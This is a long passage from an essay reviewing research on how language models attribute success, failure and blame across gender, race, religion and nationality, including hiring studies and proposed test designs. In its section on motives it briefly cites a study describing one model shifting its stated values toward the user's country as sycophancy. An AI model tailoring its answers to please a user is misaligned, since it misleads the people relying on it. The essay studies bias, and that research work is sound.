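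However, the researchers scored each tweet's tone from its words, so "I've been crying all day because my grandmother died" would count as a negative tweet with a female cause, even though it doesn't blame her. The study shows that text associates men and women with different kinds of effects, but it doesn't show that people blame women more than men for the same failure.

The patterns that psychologists describe may also be hard to recognise in ordinary writing. *Do they mean 'us'?* (2024) discusses earlier research in which neural networks were more accurate than people at telling whether online writers were talking about their own group or another one. But when the researchers probed what the networks had learned, they didn't find the differences in language that people could see. A model can therefore learn something about groups from text without learning the bias that Maass described.

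### How Raj and colleagues tested three models

Researchers can test directly for unequal attribution by giving a model the same success or failure with different people's names and asking for the cause. Raj and colleagues published a large test of this kind in July 2026, after releasing an earlier version in May 2025. The versions differ in places, and the account below follows the later one unless noted.

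The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 400 templates covering ten areas of life, including education, sport, healthcare and work, with 20 successes and 20 failures in each. In one template, a person wins a national mathematics competition. The model being tested must choose one of four explanations: they practised for months, they had a natural gift, the questions were easy for them, or they were lucky that the questions covered something they had recently studied.

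Raj and colleagues filled in the templates with people from six racial groups, six religions and 15 nationalities, using five male and five female names for each group. This produced about 140,000 prompts in three settings:

- **Single-Actor.** The prompt describes one person's success or failure.
- **Actor-Actor.** Two people both succeed or both fail, and the model explains each result.
- **Actor-Observer.** Another person suggests a cause, such as luck, before the model chooses its own.

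They tested Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The numbers before the "B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All three are much less capable than the models available in late 2026. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, dates from late 2024.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the researchers could measure its preferences without relying only on the answer it chose. Their score is

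*d* = (*p*<sub>effort</sub> + *p*<sub>ability</sub>) − (*p*<sub>difficulty</sub> + *p*<sub>luck</sub>)

Suppose a model gives effort a probability of 0.45, ability 0.25, task difficulty 0.10 and luck 0.20. Then *d* is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. A positive score means that the model favours internal causes, which amounts to credit for a success and blame for a failure. (Raj and colleagues say they used log probabilities, so their published scores may not be on the same scale as this example.)

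For the other two settings, they subtracted the new score from the person's score when alone. If a winner scores 0.40 alone and 0.50 alongside another winner, the shift is −0.10. A negative shift means the second person's presence made the explanation more internal.

### The summary and the detailed results

Raj and colleagues conclude from the Single-Actor results that marginalised groups receive "less credit for success and more blame for failure", but many of their detailed results don't fit this conclusion.

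Raj and colleagues report that Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal attributions than men from the same groups, but they don't separate successes from failures in this result. If the attributions were for successes, the women got more credit than the men, which contradicts the summary. If they were for failures, the women got more blame, which supports it.

White and Black men received mostly external attributions. In the 2025 version, Raj and colleagues interpreted this as both groups getting less credit for their successes. If that summary is right, the result is unsurprising for Black men, but a bias in favour of dominant groups should have produced the opposite for White men, who are dominant in many of the societies the test covers. The later version calls the finding counterintuitive. The models also tended to explain the failures of Russian, French, German,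 Japanese and Korean people internally, and it is hard to describe all of these nationalities as marginalised.

The Actor-Actor results for race are easier to compare with the claim because Raj and colleagues discuss success and failure separately. The table shows how Qwen's explanations shifted when a second person was present, alongside the shifts expected from unequal attribution if White people are the dominant group.

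| Group and outcome | Expected shift | Qwen's shift |
|---|---|---|
| White, success | more internal | more internal |
| East Asian, success | less internal | less internal |
| White, failure | less internal | more internal |
| East Asian, failure | more internal | less internal |

The findings about success fit the expected pattern, but those about failure reverse it. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the greater blame for White people's failures runs counter to real-world power relations. The norm of internality would produce this combination if people applied it when explaining the successes and failures of those they value.

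A shift can also favour someone who still ends up with the lower score. If a White person's score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in company while an East Asian person's falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the shifts favour the White person, but the East Asian person still receives more internal credit.

In the Actor-Observer setting, naming the observer's group often changed the explanations, but Raj and colleagues' results disagree about which model it affected most. One comparison shows larger shifts in Qwen and Llama than in Aya, while another shows that, for successes, the observer's group affected Aya most and Llama least. Only the observer's group changes in this setting. If someone who saw the competition says the winner was lucky, a good reasoner should treat that as some evidence, but it would be harder to justify trusting the same remark more from a Christian than from a Hindu.

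The clearest differences were between models and had little to do with groups. Aya relied mostly on task difficulty and luck, whereas Qwen and Llama relied most on effort. Within the Llama family, explanations shifted from external towards internal causes as model size increased from one billion to 70 billion parameters, and the trend was similar for race, religion and nationality. A preference for one kind of cause that applies equally to every group can't by itself create a gap between them.

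### What the scores leave open

In the Single-Actor setting, Raj and colleagues tested whether each score differed from zero. For race, they ran 240 tests on Llama, one for every combination of six groups, two genders, ten areas of life and two outcomes. After they corrected for the number of tests, 208 scores still differed significantly from zero. This is strong evidence that Llama favored one kind of cause over the other, but if every score had been about 0.40, all 240 tests could have been significant without any difference between groups.

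If men score 0.40 and women 0.35, both scores may be clearly above zero, but only a test of the 0.05 gap can show whether the model treats men and women differently. Comparing which groups have significant scores doesn't answer this, because a score of 0.10 might just pass the significance threshold and a score of 0.08 just miss it, even though they differ by only 0.02.

Adding effort and ability together hides the difference found among the mathematics teachers. Suppose a model assigns 0.60 to ability and 0.10 to effort for a man's win, and the reverse for a woman's. If luck and difficulty together get 0.30 in each case, both wins score 0.40 and *d* shows no difference, even though the model attributes his mainly to ability and hers mainly to effort. Raj and colleagues accept that separating these causes could reveal stereotypes their score misses.

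The failures also don't always match the successes. The first education template, for example, pairs winning a national mathematics competition with failing a final exam. Some failures include their cause, such as forgetting to submit an essay or missing out on promotion "due to underperformance", so an internal explanation is the natural answer whoever the person is. Comparisons between groups on the same template are still fair, but comparing how much credit a group gets for success with how much blame it gets for failure is less reliable.

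Small changes in wording also had some effect. Raj and colleagues compared Llama's answers to prompts that introduced a person as "a" member of a nationality with its answers to prompts that used "who is". Llama chose the same explanation between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on the nationality and the area of life. Agreement was lowest for African people in sport, where the rewording changed one answer in five. Differences between groups would need to be larger than this noise to mean much.

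There is also no correct answer to compare the scores with, because the prompts don't describe how the person prepared or how hard the task was. A model that attributes 70% of everyone's wins to internal causes treats people equally but may still give them all too much credit.

### Blame in newer studies

More recent research on blame often finds a bias in women's favour. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each post in four versions, with a male or female narrator and a male or female other party, then asked four models whether the narrator was to blame.

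| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Changes that favoured women | Odds of blame if the narrator is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 35% lower | 9.2 times as high |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 52% lower | 8.1 times as high |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 9% lower | 2.7 times as high |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | 26% lower | 3.5 times as high |

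The odds make the effect look larger than it is in practice. The models rarely blamed the narrator, and most verdicts stayed the same whatever the genders. Changes in women's favour and changes against them partly cancelled out, leaving a net shift of between 1.7% and 5.2% of comparisons, but the shift was in the same direction in all four models.

The other person's gender mattered more than the narrator's. In one story, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because of the cost. Three of the models excused a male narrator when the partner was his boyfriend but blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend. This example shows a weakness of the design, because changing one person's gender also changes whether the couple is gay or straight. That can't explain the whole effect, because the models shifted towards blaming the narrator when the other person became a woman, whether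 the narrator was a man or a woman, and many of the conflicts didn't involve couples.

For gender, these results show the opposite of the unequal attribution pattern for failure. They agree better with the first experiment by Erkal and colleagues, in which people blamed male leaders more than female ones. However, Sharma and colleagues note that stereotypes of women as kinder and of men as more competent are both common, and people can hold both at once. A model that excuses a woman in a quarrel might still attribute her win in a mathematics competition to luck.

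In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame someone deserved. They kept only questions on which two psychologists independently gave the same answer. The models partly agreed with the psychologists, and larger models tended to agree more.

Yu and colleagues also found that some models contain traces of the considerations people use in assigning blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or could have prevented the outcome. When they strengthened or weakened these traces, the models' judgements tended to change in the direction that attribution theory predicts. So a model's answers about blame can depend on more than which words usually appear near a name. But the study doesn't compare groups, because it randomised names and genders to prevent them from influencing the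 results. Agreement with two psychologists also doesn't guarantee that a model is right, since experts can share a bias.

### Which groups models favour in hiring

Research on hiring covers more models and more groups. Researchers usually ask the models for a score or a decision, not a cause, but the results show which groups models favour when candidates have the same record.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) described an experiment that gave résumés names associated with a particular gender and race. An and colleagues published the results in 2025. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), the experiment covered about 361,000 résumés, and a GPT model rated women more favourably but Black men less favourably. A general bias against marginalised groups would have lowered women's scores too. In Yarkin and colleagues'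 experiment with people, by contrast, the white man had an advantage over everyone else.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They showed each model pairs of applicants for real American jobs who differed only in name, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, invited only the white applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. It treated both applicants alike in the remaining pairs.

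None of the newer models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, though two of these results were weak. Four showed no clear difference. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or gender.

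Gao and colleagues think that companies' later training of their models first reversed the bias in the text and then moved the models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of the models they studied dates from 2023. In their results, Llama-3.3-70B, which Raj and colleagues also tested, treated Black and white applicants about equally and favoured women.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, Llama-3.3-70B again scored women slightly higher than men with the same qualifications, though the difference wasn't significant. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all scored women significantly higher.

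Whether newer models favour women or men can depend on the question. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral) to estimate each person's salary. All five gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, whether the prompt told them to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior one.

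Part of this gap came from the way the researchers described people. They used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions, because real references often differ this way. Using 300 résumés and four models, they separated the effect of these descriptions from the effect of the name, title and pronouns. Descriptions associated with men raised the estimated salary in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior recruiter.

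The models also wrote short recommendations, which used more words for warmth and fewer for initiative when the candidate was a woman. Most of that difference came from the descriptions in the résumés, and changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect. A model may therefore repeat a stereotype already in an application, even if it would describe a man and a woman alike when their résumés contained the same descriptions.

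## How to find out which explanation fits a model

If a language model attributes a man's win to talent and a woman's to hard work, we can't tell why from this difference alone. The model might be reasoning carelessly, or reasoning well from low expectations of women. It might have learned which explanations people approve of, or picked up a society's ranking of men and women from its training text. Researchers can try to distinguish these possibilities by changing another factor and seeing how the difference responds.

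Each test starts with two prompts that differ only in whether a man or a woman wins the mathematics competition. The researcher scores the model's explanations separately for ability and effort, records the gap between the man's and the woman's scores, then makes one other change to both prompts or to the model.

| Possible source of the gap | What the researcher changes | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
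|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | The model reasons before answering | The gap shrinks | The gap stays the same or grows |
| Stereotype expectations | The prompts add evidence about the winner | The gap shrinks | The gap stays the same or grows |
| Stereotype expectations | The prompts state obstacles the winner faced | Credit for ability rises | Credit stays the same or falls |
| Norms about what to say | The audience, the model's role or its later training | The gap changes | The gap never changes |
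| A hierarchy in the text | The language and the country | The gap follows local rank | The model favours the same group everywhere |

These designs are inferred from theories about people. Studies from 2025 and 2026 used designs similar to several of these, but few measured how models explain success and failure.

### Time to reason

The closest test of the reasoning explanation is *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (Shiotani, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2026). It bases its definition of bias on Pettigrew's ultimate attribution error and offers models two answers that make the same recommendation for different reasons. In one case, someone who can't reach the top of a cupboard should ask Lucas, a Dutch man, either because Dutch people are tall or because he is standing closer. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers immediately chose the neutral reason 48.1% of the time,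 and the version that reasons first chose it 95.8% of the time.

This support is weaker than it looks because the benchmark has only 27 cases, which the researchers turned into 216 questions by varying the instructions and the order of the answers. The version that answers immediately contradicted itself in 24 of the 27 cases, so it may have been close to guessing. The prompts also included the definition of bias, and a model that reasons first may simply be better at applying it.

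In a smaller comparison with a similar result, *BiasTrace* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave fewer biased answers at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. Its reasoning also acknowledged bias more often, in 7.1% of cases at medium effort compared with 1.5% at low effort. Part of the improvement could therefore come from noticing that the question was about bias, rather than from drawing a better inference.

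Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, found no consistent benefit from asking models to think step by step. They gave five open models questions about gender without enough information to answer them, so the right answer was always that nobody could tell. The instruction raised one Llama model's share of right answers from 43% to 76% on one set of questions, but lowered Qwen-32B's from 78% to 69% on another. It also made QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, lean further towards the stereotyped answer over its opposite on all four sets, though the change on one was tiny.

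Pearman and colleagues also classified more than 27,000 of the models' chains of reasoning and found them about as coherent before biased answers as before correct ones. This is a problem for the view that bias comes from bad reasoning, but we would expect it if models sometimes reason coherently from a stereotype. Keck and Babcock's participants did something similar when further thought led them to excuse the woman more than the man.

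A better test would include a problem without social groups, such as judging what a writer believes from an essay on Castro when the writer was assigned a side. If extra reasoning made a model allow more for the assignment and also shrank its gender gap, unfinished correction would be a plausible cause of both biases. If only the gender gap shrank, the model might have learned to be careful about gender in particular.

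### Evidence about the winner

To test for stereotype expectations, researchers need to measure the model's expectations before it sees any results. Suppose the prompts say that 90% of skilled competitors and 30% of unskilled ones win each contest, and that the results of different contests are independent. The researchers ask the model how likely a competitor is to be skilled before any contest, after one win and after three wins. Under Bayes' rule, the first answer determines what the other two should be. The table shows invented answers for three models.

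| | Before (man / woman) | After one win | After three wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, starting from 70% and 40% | 70% / 40% | 88% / 67% | 98% / 95% |
| Model X | 70% / 40% | 86% / 65% | 97% / 93% |
| Model Y | 70% / 40% | 88% / 52% | 98% / 63% |
| Model Z | 70% / 70% | 88% / 67% | 98% / 80% |

Model X fits the expectation account because its gap falls from 30 points to 4, at about the rate Bayes' rule requires. Model Y starts with the same expectations as Model X but gives the woman too little credit for winning, so its gap grows to 35 points. Model Z has the same expectations for both competitors but still treats their wins differently, so different expectations of their skill can't explain the difference.

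The comparison with Bayes' rule matters because two percentages that both rise towards 100% will end up close together anyway. It also lets us check whether a model's answers follow from its own starting estimates, a standard of correctness that Raj and colleagues' prompts lack.

The researcher can then add an obstacle to the prompts, such as evening training sessions that clash with women's family duties, so that only 70% of skilled women and 10% of unskilled women win. A model that starts with a 40% probability that the woman is skilled should now move to 82% after one win. If it still answers 67%, it has ignored the obstacle.

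Published studies cover only parts of this design. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that mentioning a relevant occupation always raised expertise scores, while other details generally changed them much less. This suggests that information about an individual can have a large effect, but it doesn't show that such information closes gaps between groups. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) gave three open models a social media user's goal and the context of the message. It reports less bias in how the models weighed personal and situational causes, but this doesn't show that they treated two groups alike.

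Yu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of obstacles. They varied whether people in their scenarios could have prevented a harm and whether someone had pressured them to act. But they asked about blame for harm, not credit for success, and did not compare groups. A researcher could adapt their scenarios by giving each person the same constraint and changing only the group that person belongs to.

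### Audience, role and later training

A model that has learned what people approve of should explain the same win differently to different readers. A researcher could tell the model in separate prompts that its answer will go to the winner's school, to a newspaper or into a private research file, and each time also ask how likely the winner is to win next year. If the gap in explanations changes with the reader but the gap in forecasts doesn't, the norm probably affects the model's explanations more than its expectations. This test is an inference from norm theory.

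Raj and colleagues' setting with an observer is a partial precedent, but their observer also suggested a cause, so the model received evidence as well as an audience. Keita and colleagues found that telling models to act as a senior recruiter instead of an ordinary one widened the gender gap in estimated salaries for some models and narrowed it for others. The gap did depend on the role, as the norm explanation predicts. But a change in either direction would fit that prediction, so researchers should state beforehand which roles they expect to widen the gap.

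Testing for category norms requires a different prompt. Following Hegarty, a researcher could ask a model to explain in its own words why men and women differ in some respect, repeat the prompt with the two groups' results swapped, and count the references to each group. If the model wrote equally about both, that would be evidence against the idea that it treats men as the default.

To see what later training contributes, researchers can compare a model before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) did this for three families of models and found only modest changes in how strongly they preferred stereotypes. When the researchers transferred internal states associated with bias between the earlier and later versions, the states had similar effects in both. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* reports that training models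 to follow instructions raised expertise scores in general but barely changed how the groups ranked.

Developers can change how much a model defers to norms. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that this kind of training made Llama more willing to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more inclined to follow the norms. Together, these findings make it unlikely that later training is the main source of models' stereotypes. Norms could still contribute, because the people who wrote the original text were also following norms when they explained things.

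### Language and country

If a model's training text reflects a society's hierarchy, the model's explanations should change when the hierarchy does. To test this, prompts could describe a Hindu or a Muslim winner, set the competition in India or Pakistan, and use Hindi, Urdu or English. If the hypothesis is right, the model should give Hindus more credit for winning in the Indian versions and Muslims more credit in the Pakistani ones. Favouring the same group equally in every version would count against it.

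*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that language matters. The researchers had 23 models write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which others the model added. People in the UK then judged which recurring combinations of characteristics were harmful stereotypes. About half of the harmful stereotypes a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. When writing in a given language, models tended to produce more harmful stereotypes about minorities in the places associated with that language, and fewer about the majority there.

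Christians were an exception, because models produced more harmful stereotypes about them in languages associated with mostly Christian countries. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models can associate the word "Christian" with a stigmatised group, such as working-class Latin American immigrants when the prompt is in English. This may be right, but researchers can easily fit a hierarchy explanation to a contrary result if they decide afterwards which group the model associated with the word.

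The effect of prompt language varies a lot by topic. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested political neutrality in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that translating prompts about rival countries into Russian, French and Chinese changed the results only marginally. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language changed the size of biases about politicians, countries and companies but not their direction.

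Some of this disagreement may come from confusing the language of a prompt with the society it asks about. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) asked models about the warmth and competence of people from 34 Chinese regions. Chinese and English prompts produced similar rankings, with correlations of at least 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But both sets of prompts asked about the same regions, so a model that had learned China's regional hierarchy would be expected to answer similarly in both languages.

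Researchers therefore need to vary language and country separately. *BIPOLAR* (2025) proposes prompts about conflicts between countries that change either the language or the nationality whose perspective the model should take. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) made this comparison for individualism, which norm theorists think encourages internal explanations. In all three models tested, naming a country had the strongest influence. Also using the local language made Claude's answers even less individualist, but another model followed the stated country regardless of language.

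Even if the gap followed rank perfectly, that wouldn't show how the hierarchy had produced it. A hierarchy can create the low expectations that a model learns. If that happened, the gap should also shrink when the prompt adds evidence about the winner.

### Can a model have a motive?

The later version of system justification theory raises another problem, because it explains people's judgements by their wish to see the hierarchy they live in as fair. A language model has no income, status or social group to protect, so it has no obvious reason to wish for this. The people who wrote its training text may have had this motive, but a model can reproduce their explanations without sharing the motive.

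Experiments that provide evidence of a motive in people therefore provide weaker evidence of one in a model. Suppose a researcher repeated the Israeli experiment with a model, and it contrasted Ashkenazi and Sephardic Jews more sharply after reading that the country was deteriorating. This could be because the model had learned how people write when they feel threatened. In Jost and Banaji's original account, people absorb stereotypes from an ideological environment. That account applies more easily to a model because it doesn't require a motive.

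Later training rewards answers that people like. This may make a wish for approval seem easier to attribute to a model, but the rewards explain its agreeable answers whether or not it wants anything. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* calls one model's shift towards the values of the user's stated country a form of sycophancy. The developers' motives, such as a wish not to offend customers, may matter more than any the model has.

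Behaviour that served the same end in different ways would be much stronger evidence of a motive than a gap in attributions. For example, a model might leave out a woman's good record, cast doubt on the record when someone else supplied it, and then call her win lucky. If it did this consistently, and only when men's reputation was at stake, imitation would be a less convincing explanation.

### Should bias research start from power?

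Some researchers would object to starting with these tests. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, or to whom. They argue that researchers should first ask how social hierarchies, beliefs about language and language technology shape one another, or they risk measuring whatever is convenient.

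Their main example is African-American English. Some systems for detecting offensive posts rated tweets with features of this dialect as more offensive than other tweets. Blodgett and colleagues think this matters because schools, landlords and courts have long penalised people for speaking this way, which a researcher would miss by treating the ratings as just another loss of accuracy.

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, ask why people talk about bias when they mean power. In 2015, Facebook's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as not real. Adding more Indigenous names to the data might have helped, and Miceli and colleagues call this approach "not wrong" but insufficient, because it leaves open who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needed a real-name policy at all. They make a similar point about low-paid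 data labelers. Researchers often look for bias in these workers' opinions, although the workers apply categories set by managers and clients.

This argument is persuasive when applied to attribution. Someone chose ability, effort, difficulty and luck as the possible answers, and none of them fits well when a woman missed training to look after her brothers. We also can't tell which gaps to worry about without knowing which groups have less power.

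The claim that a model reproduces a social hierarchy is about what the model does, and it could be false. To test it, researchers have to say what the model would do differently if the claim were false, and then check whether it does. An analysis of social power can help them choose the groups, possible answers and harms to look for, but it can't replace the test.

Much of Blodgett and colleagues' criticism supports this reply. They want researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way and to whom, which would make the behaviour easier to measure. They also complain that 30 of the papers gave unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed techniques to deal with it.

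A standard can be useful without being neutral. Miceli and colleagues think data can never represent an absolute truth, so they might answer that every standard reflects somebody's point of view. The standard "Give the same explanation for the same result when you know the same things about both people" does openly express a value, but people who reject that value can still agree on whether a model meets the standard.

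### What changes when a name changes

All of these tests rely on an identity swap, and some philosophers doubt that a swap can isolate the effect of identity. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) criticises the idea that sex is a separate trait whose effects researchers can isolate. It discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap disappeared when researchers compared applicants to the same department, because women more often applied to competitive ones. In a common analysis, researchers treat choice of department as an effect of sex and ask what would happen if sex changed while the department stayed the same.

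Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such patterns are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. In the same way, they argue, the Pope is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, even though an individual Catholic may reject his authority, so it makes little sense to ask about the effect of Catholicism apart from him. They write that "math is a male-y thing", and that if it weren't, being a woman who does mathematics would mean something different. They add that an official who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational, but that this would lack the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no such social meaning.

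On this view, the two prompts about the competition don't describe the same event. A woman's win may be an exception, and she may have had to overcome more. The problem is clearer in the Reddit stories that Sharma and colleagues rewrote, where changing one partner's gender also changed whether the couple was gay or straight. Equal answers are also less obviously fair. If a model accounts for the obstacles women face in mathematics, it may be justified in giving the woman more credit for ability.

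Defenders of causal models, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, answer that we can reason about changing one thing alone even if nobody could do it in practice. That may not satisfy Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that the thing itself would become something else. A more modest defence works better for language models. The researcher changes a word, not a person's sex, and can leave the other words alone. If the model's answer then changes reliably, the word caused the change, whichever account of sex is right.

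Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept this, since they agree that researchers can tell a decision-maker different things about a candidate and observe the decisions. Their argument is about what the result means. An identity-swap test can show that a model responds to a woman's name, but we need to know what the name signifies in that society to judge whether the response is unfair.

Sometimes a name doesn't suggest the group researchers intended. Keita and colleagues checked whether four models could identify the group suggested by a sample of their résumés. The models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and white applicants may therefore be closer to comparing a Black applicant with one whose race isn't stated, which is how a category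 norm would work.

A single swap can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a Llama model assigned to two opposite statements about boys and girls. The scores are average log probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a more probable statement.

| Statement | Boys | Girls | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
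| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The model assigns both statements a higher probability when they are about girls. Testing only the first would therefore suggest that the model associates girls with being good at mathematics, while testing only the second would suggest the opposite. Stepanova and colleagues subtract the second difference from the first and get 0.15, which indicates a small association between boys and being good at mathematics. They found contradictions of this kind for between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes they tested, across several models and four languages. A researcher who finds that a model is more likely to call a woman's win lucky should therefore check whether it is also more likely to call her win deserved.

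## How to correct a model, and toward what

Developers who know why a model explains a woman's win differently from a man's still have to decide how it should explain each one. They could aim for the same explanation for every group, the explanation the evidence best supports, or one that allows for the obstacles some people face. These aims can require different answers about the same person.

### One test, three answers

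Suppose a school uses a model to read the results of an entrance test for an advanced mathematics class and estimate whether each pupil is skilled. Over the years, 72% of boys and 52% of girls have passed. The school believes that 70% of boys are skilled, and that skilled boys pass 90% of the time and unskilled boys 30% of the time. (These are the invented figures used earlier for groups A and B.)

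If the model treats girls exactly like boys, a girl who passes is 88% likely to be skilled. If it assumes that the test works equally well for girls, their low pass rate implies that only about 37% of them are skilled, and a girl who passes is 63% likely to be. It could instead assume that girls are as skilled as boys but that obstacles lower their results. For example, evening preparation classes might clash with girls' family duties, so that only 70% of skilled girls and 10% of unskilled girls pass. A girl who passes is then 94% likely to be skilled.

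| How the model treats a girl's result | Skilled, if she passes | Unskilled, if she fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a boy's | 88% | 75% |
| Test results at face value | 63% | 92% |
| Equal skill, unequal obstacles | 94% | 56% |

The second and third rows fit the school's records equally well, because both imply that 52% of girls pass. To choose between them, the school would need other evidence, such as how girls do after it moves the classes to lunchtime. The first row, in which girls are as skilled as boys and have the same chances, doesn't fit the records, because it implies that 72% of girls pass. Treating girls like boys may still be a good rule, but it doesn't give the school its best estimate.

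Obstacles can also reduce skill itself. If girls who miss the classes learn less mathematics, the second row may be right about what they can do now. The school could still offer a place to a girl who had less chance to learn, but that would make up for a disadvantage rather than estimate her skill more accurately. Developers who want a model to "take account of obstacles" have to say which of the two they mean.

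### What fairness measures assume

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why disagreements like this are hard to settle with data. They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about from the measurement that stands in for it. A college may want applicants with grit, for example, but it can only see their scores on a survey about grit.

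People who think "what you see is what you get" assume that measurements are close to the truth. People who think "we're all equal" assume that groups have similar abilities, so a difference in their scores must have another cause. Friedler and colleagues show that a college can guarantee similar treatment for similar applicants only under the first assumption. Methods for preventing discrimination between groups rely on the second.

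*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. If two groups reoffend equally often but the police arrest one more often for the same crimes, a model trained on arrest records will probably learn to discriminate. Developers usually can't measure how often people really reoffend, so they have to make assumptions about it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that disagreements about fairness come from these assumptions much more than from whether a measure compares individuals or groups.

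When the school chooses between the second and third rows, it is choosing between these two assumptions. "The explanation the evidence best supports" is therefore an incomplete target until someone says what the evidence measures.

### When a model should treat groups differently

Most tests of bias favour the first row. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 give models higher scores for ignoring differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. Some depend on facts, such as American law allowing a synagogue to consider only Jews when hiring an executive director. Others depend on values, such as whether it is more harmful to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume it of an atheist.

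GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on two popular older tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing would score 0.33. More capable models were less likely to draw unwarranted distinctions, but no better at drawing warranted ones. Instructions to be unbiased usually made models worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after being given such an instruction.

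If a model's answers don't acknowledge the gap in pass rates, they can't help the school find its cause. However, this isn't easy to fix. Wang and colleagues found that when they encouraged models to recognize differences, the models also drew more distinctions where they shouldn't have.

Questions like those in the attribution tests are harder to classify. When a prompt gives only a name and a result, the best-supported answer is that nobody can tell why the person won or lost, but Raj and colleagues didn't offer that option. They point out that Mary may have missed an award because she never entered the competition, which none of their four causes covers.

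A reasonable default is for the model to explain people's outcomes the same way when it knows the same things about them, and to consider an obstacle for anyone the prompt says has faced it. A model following this default would not use a girl's name as a reason to attribute her success to luck. The default doesn't settle what the model should assume about her when it knows only that girls in general face obstacles.

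### Asking for more careful reasoning

If a model's bias comes from reasoning that stops too early, the easiest remedy is to prompt it to reason about what it has missed. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* does this in three steps. The model first writes down the user's goal or a summary of the situation, then reasons with that as a hint, and finally answers. In one example, someone posts a link for people whose horses need shelter from a wildfire. Without the first step, Llama 3 classified the post as a request for help. After writing down the user's goal, it correctly classified the post as an offer of help.

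A teacher could use the same method by asking a model to list a pupil's circumstances before explaining the pupil's result, though the experiment didn't compare groups. General instructions to avoid bias have had mixed effects even on simple reasoning errors. *CogBias* (2026) reports that they raised three models' average accuracy on questions about the fundamental attribution error from 55.5% to 60.1%, and on questions about in-group bias from 44.7% to 51.7%. But accuracy fell from 57.9% to 44.6% on questions about the halo effect, where one good quality influences people's judgement of the others.

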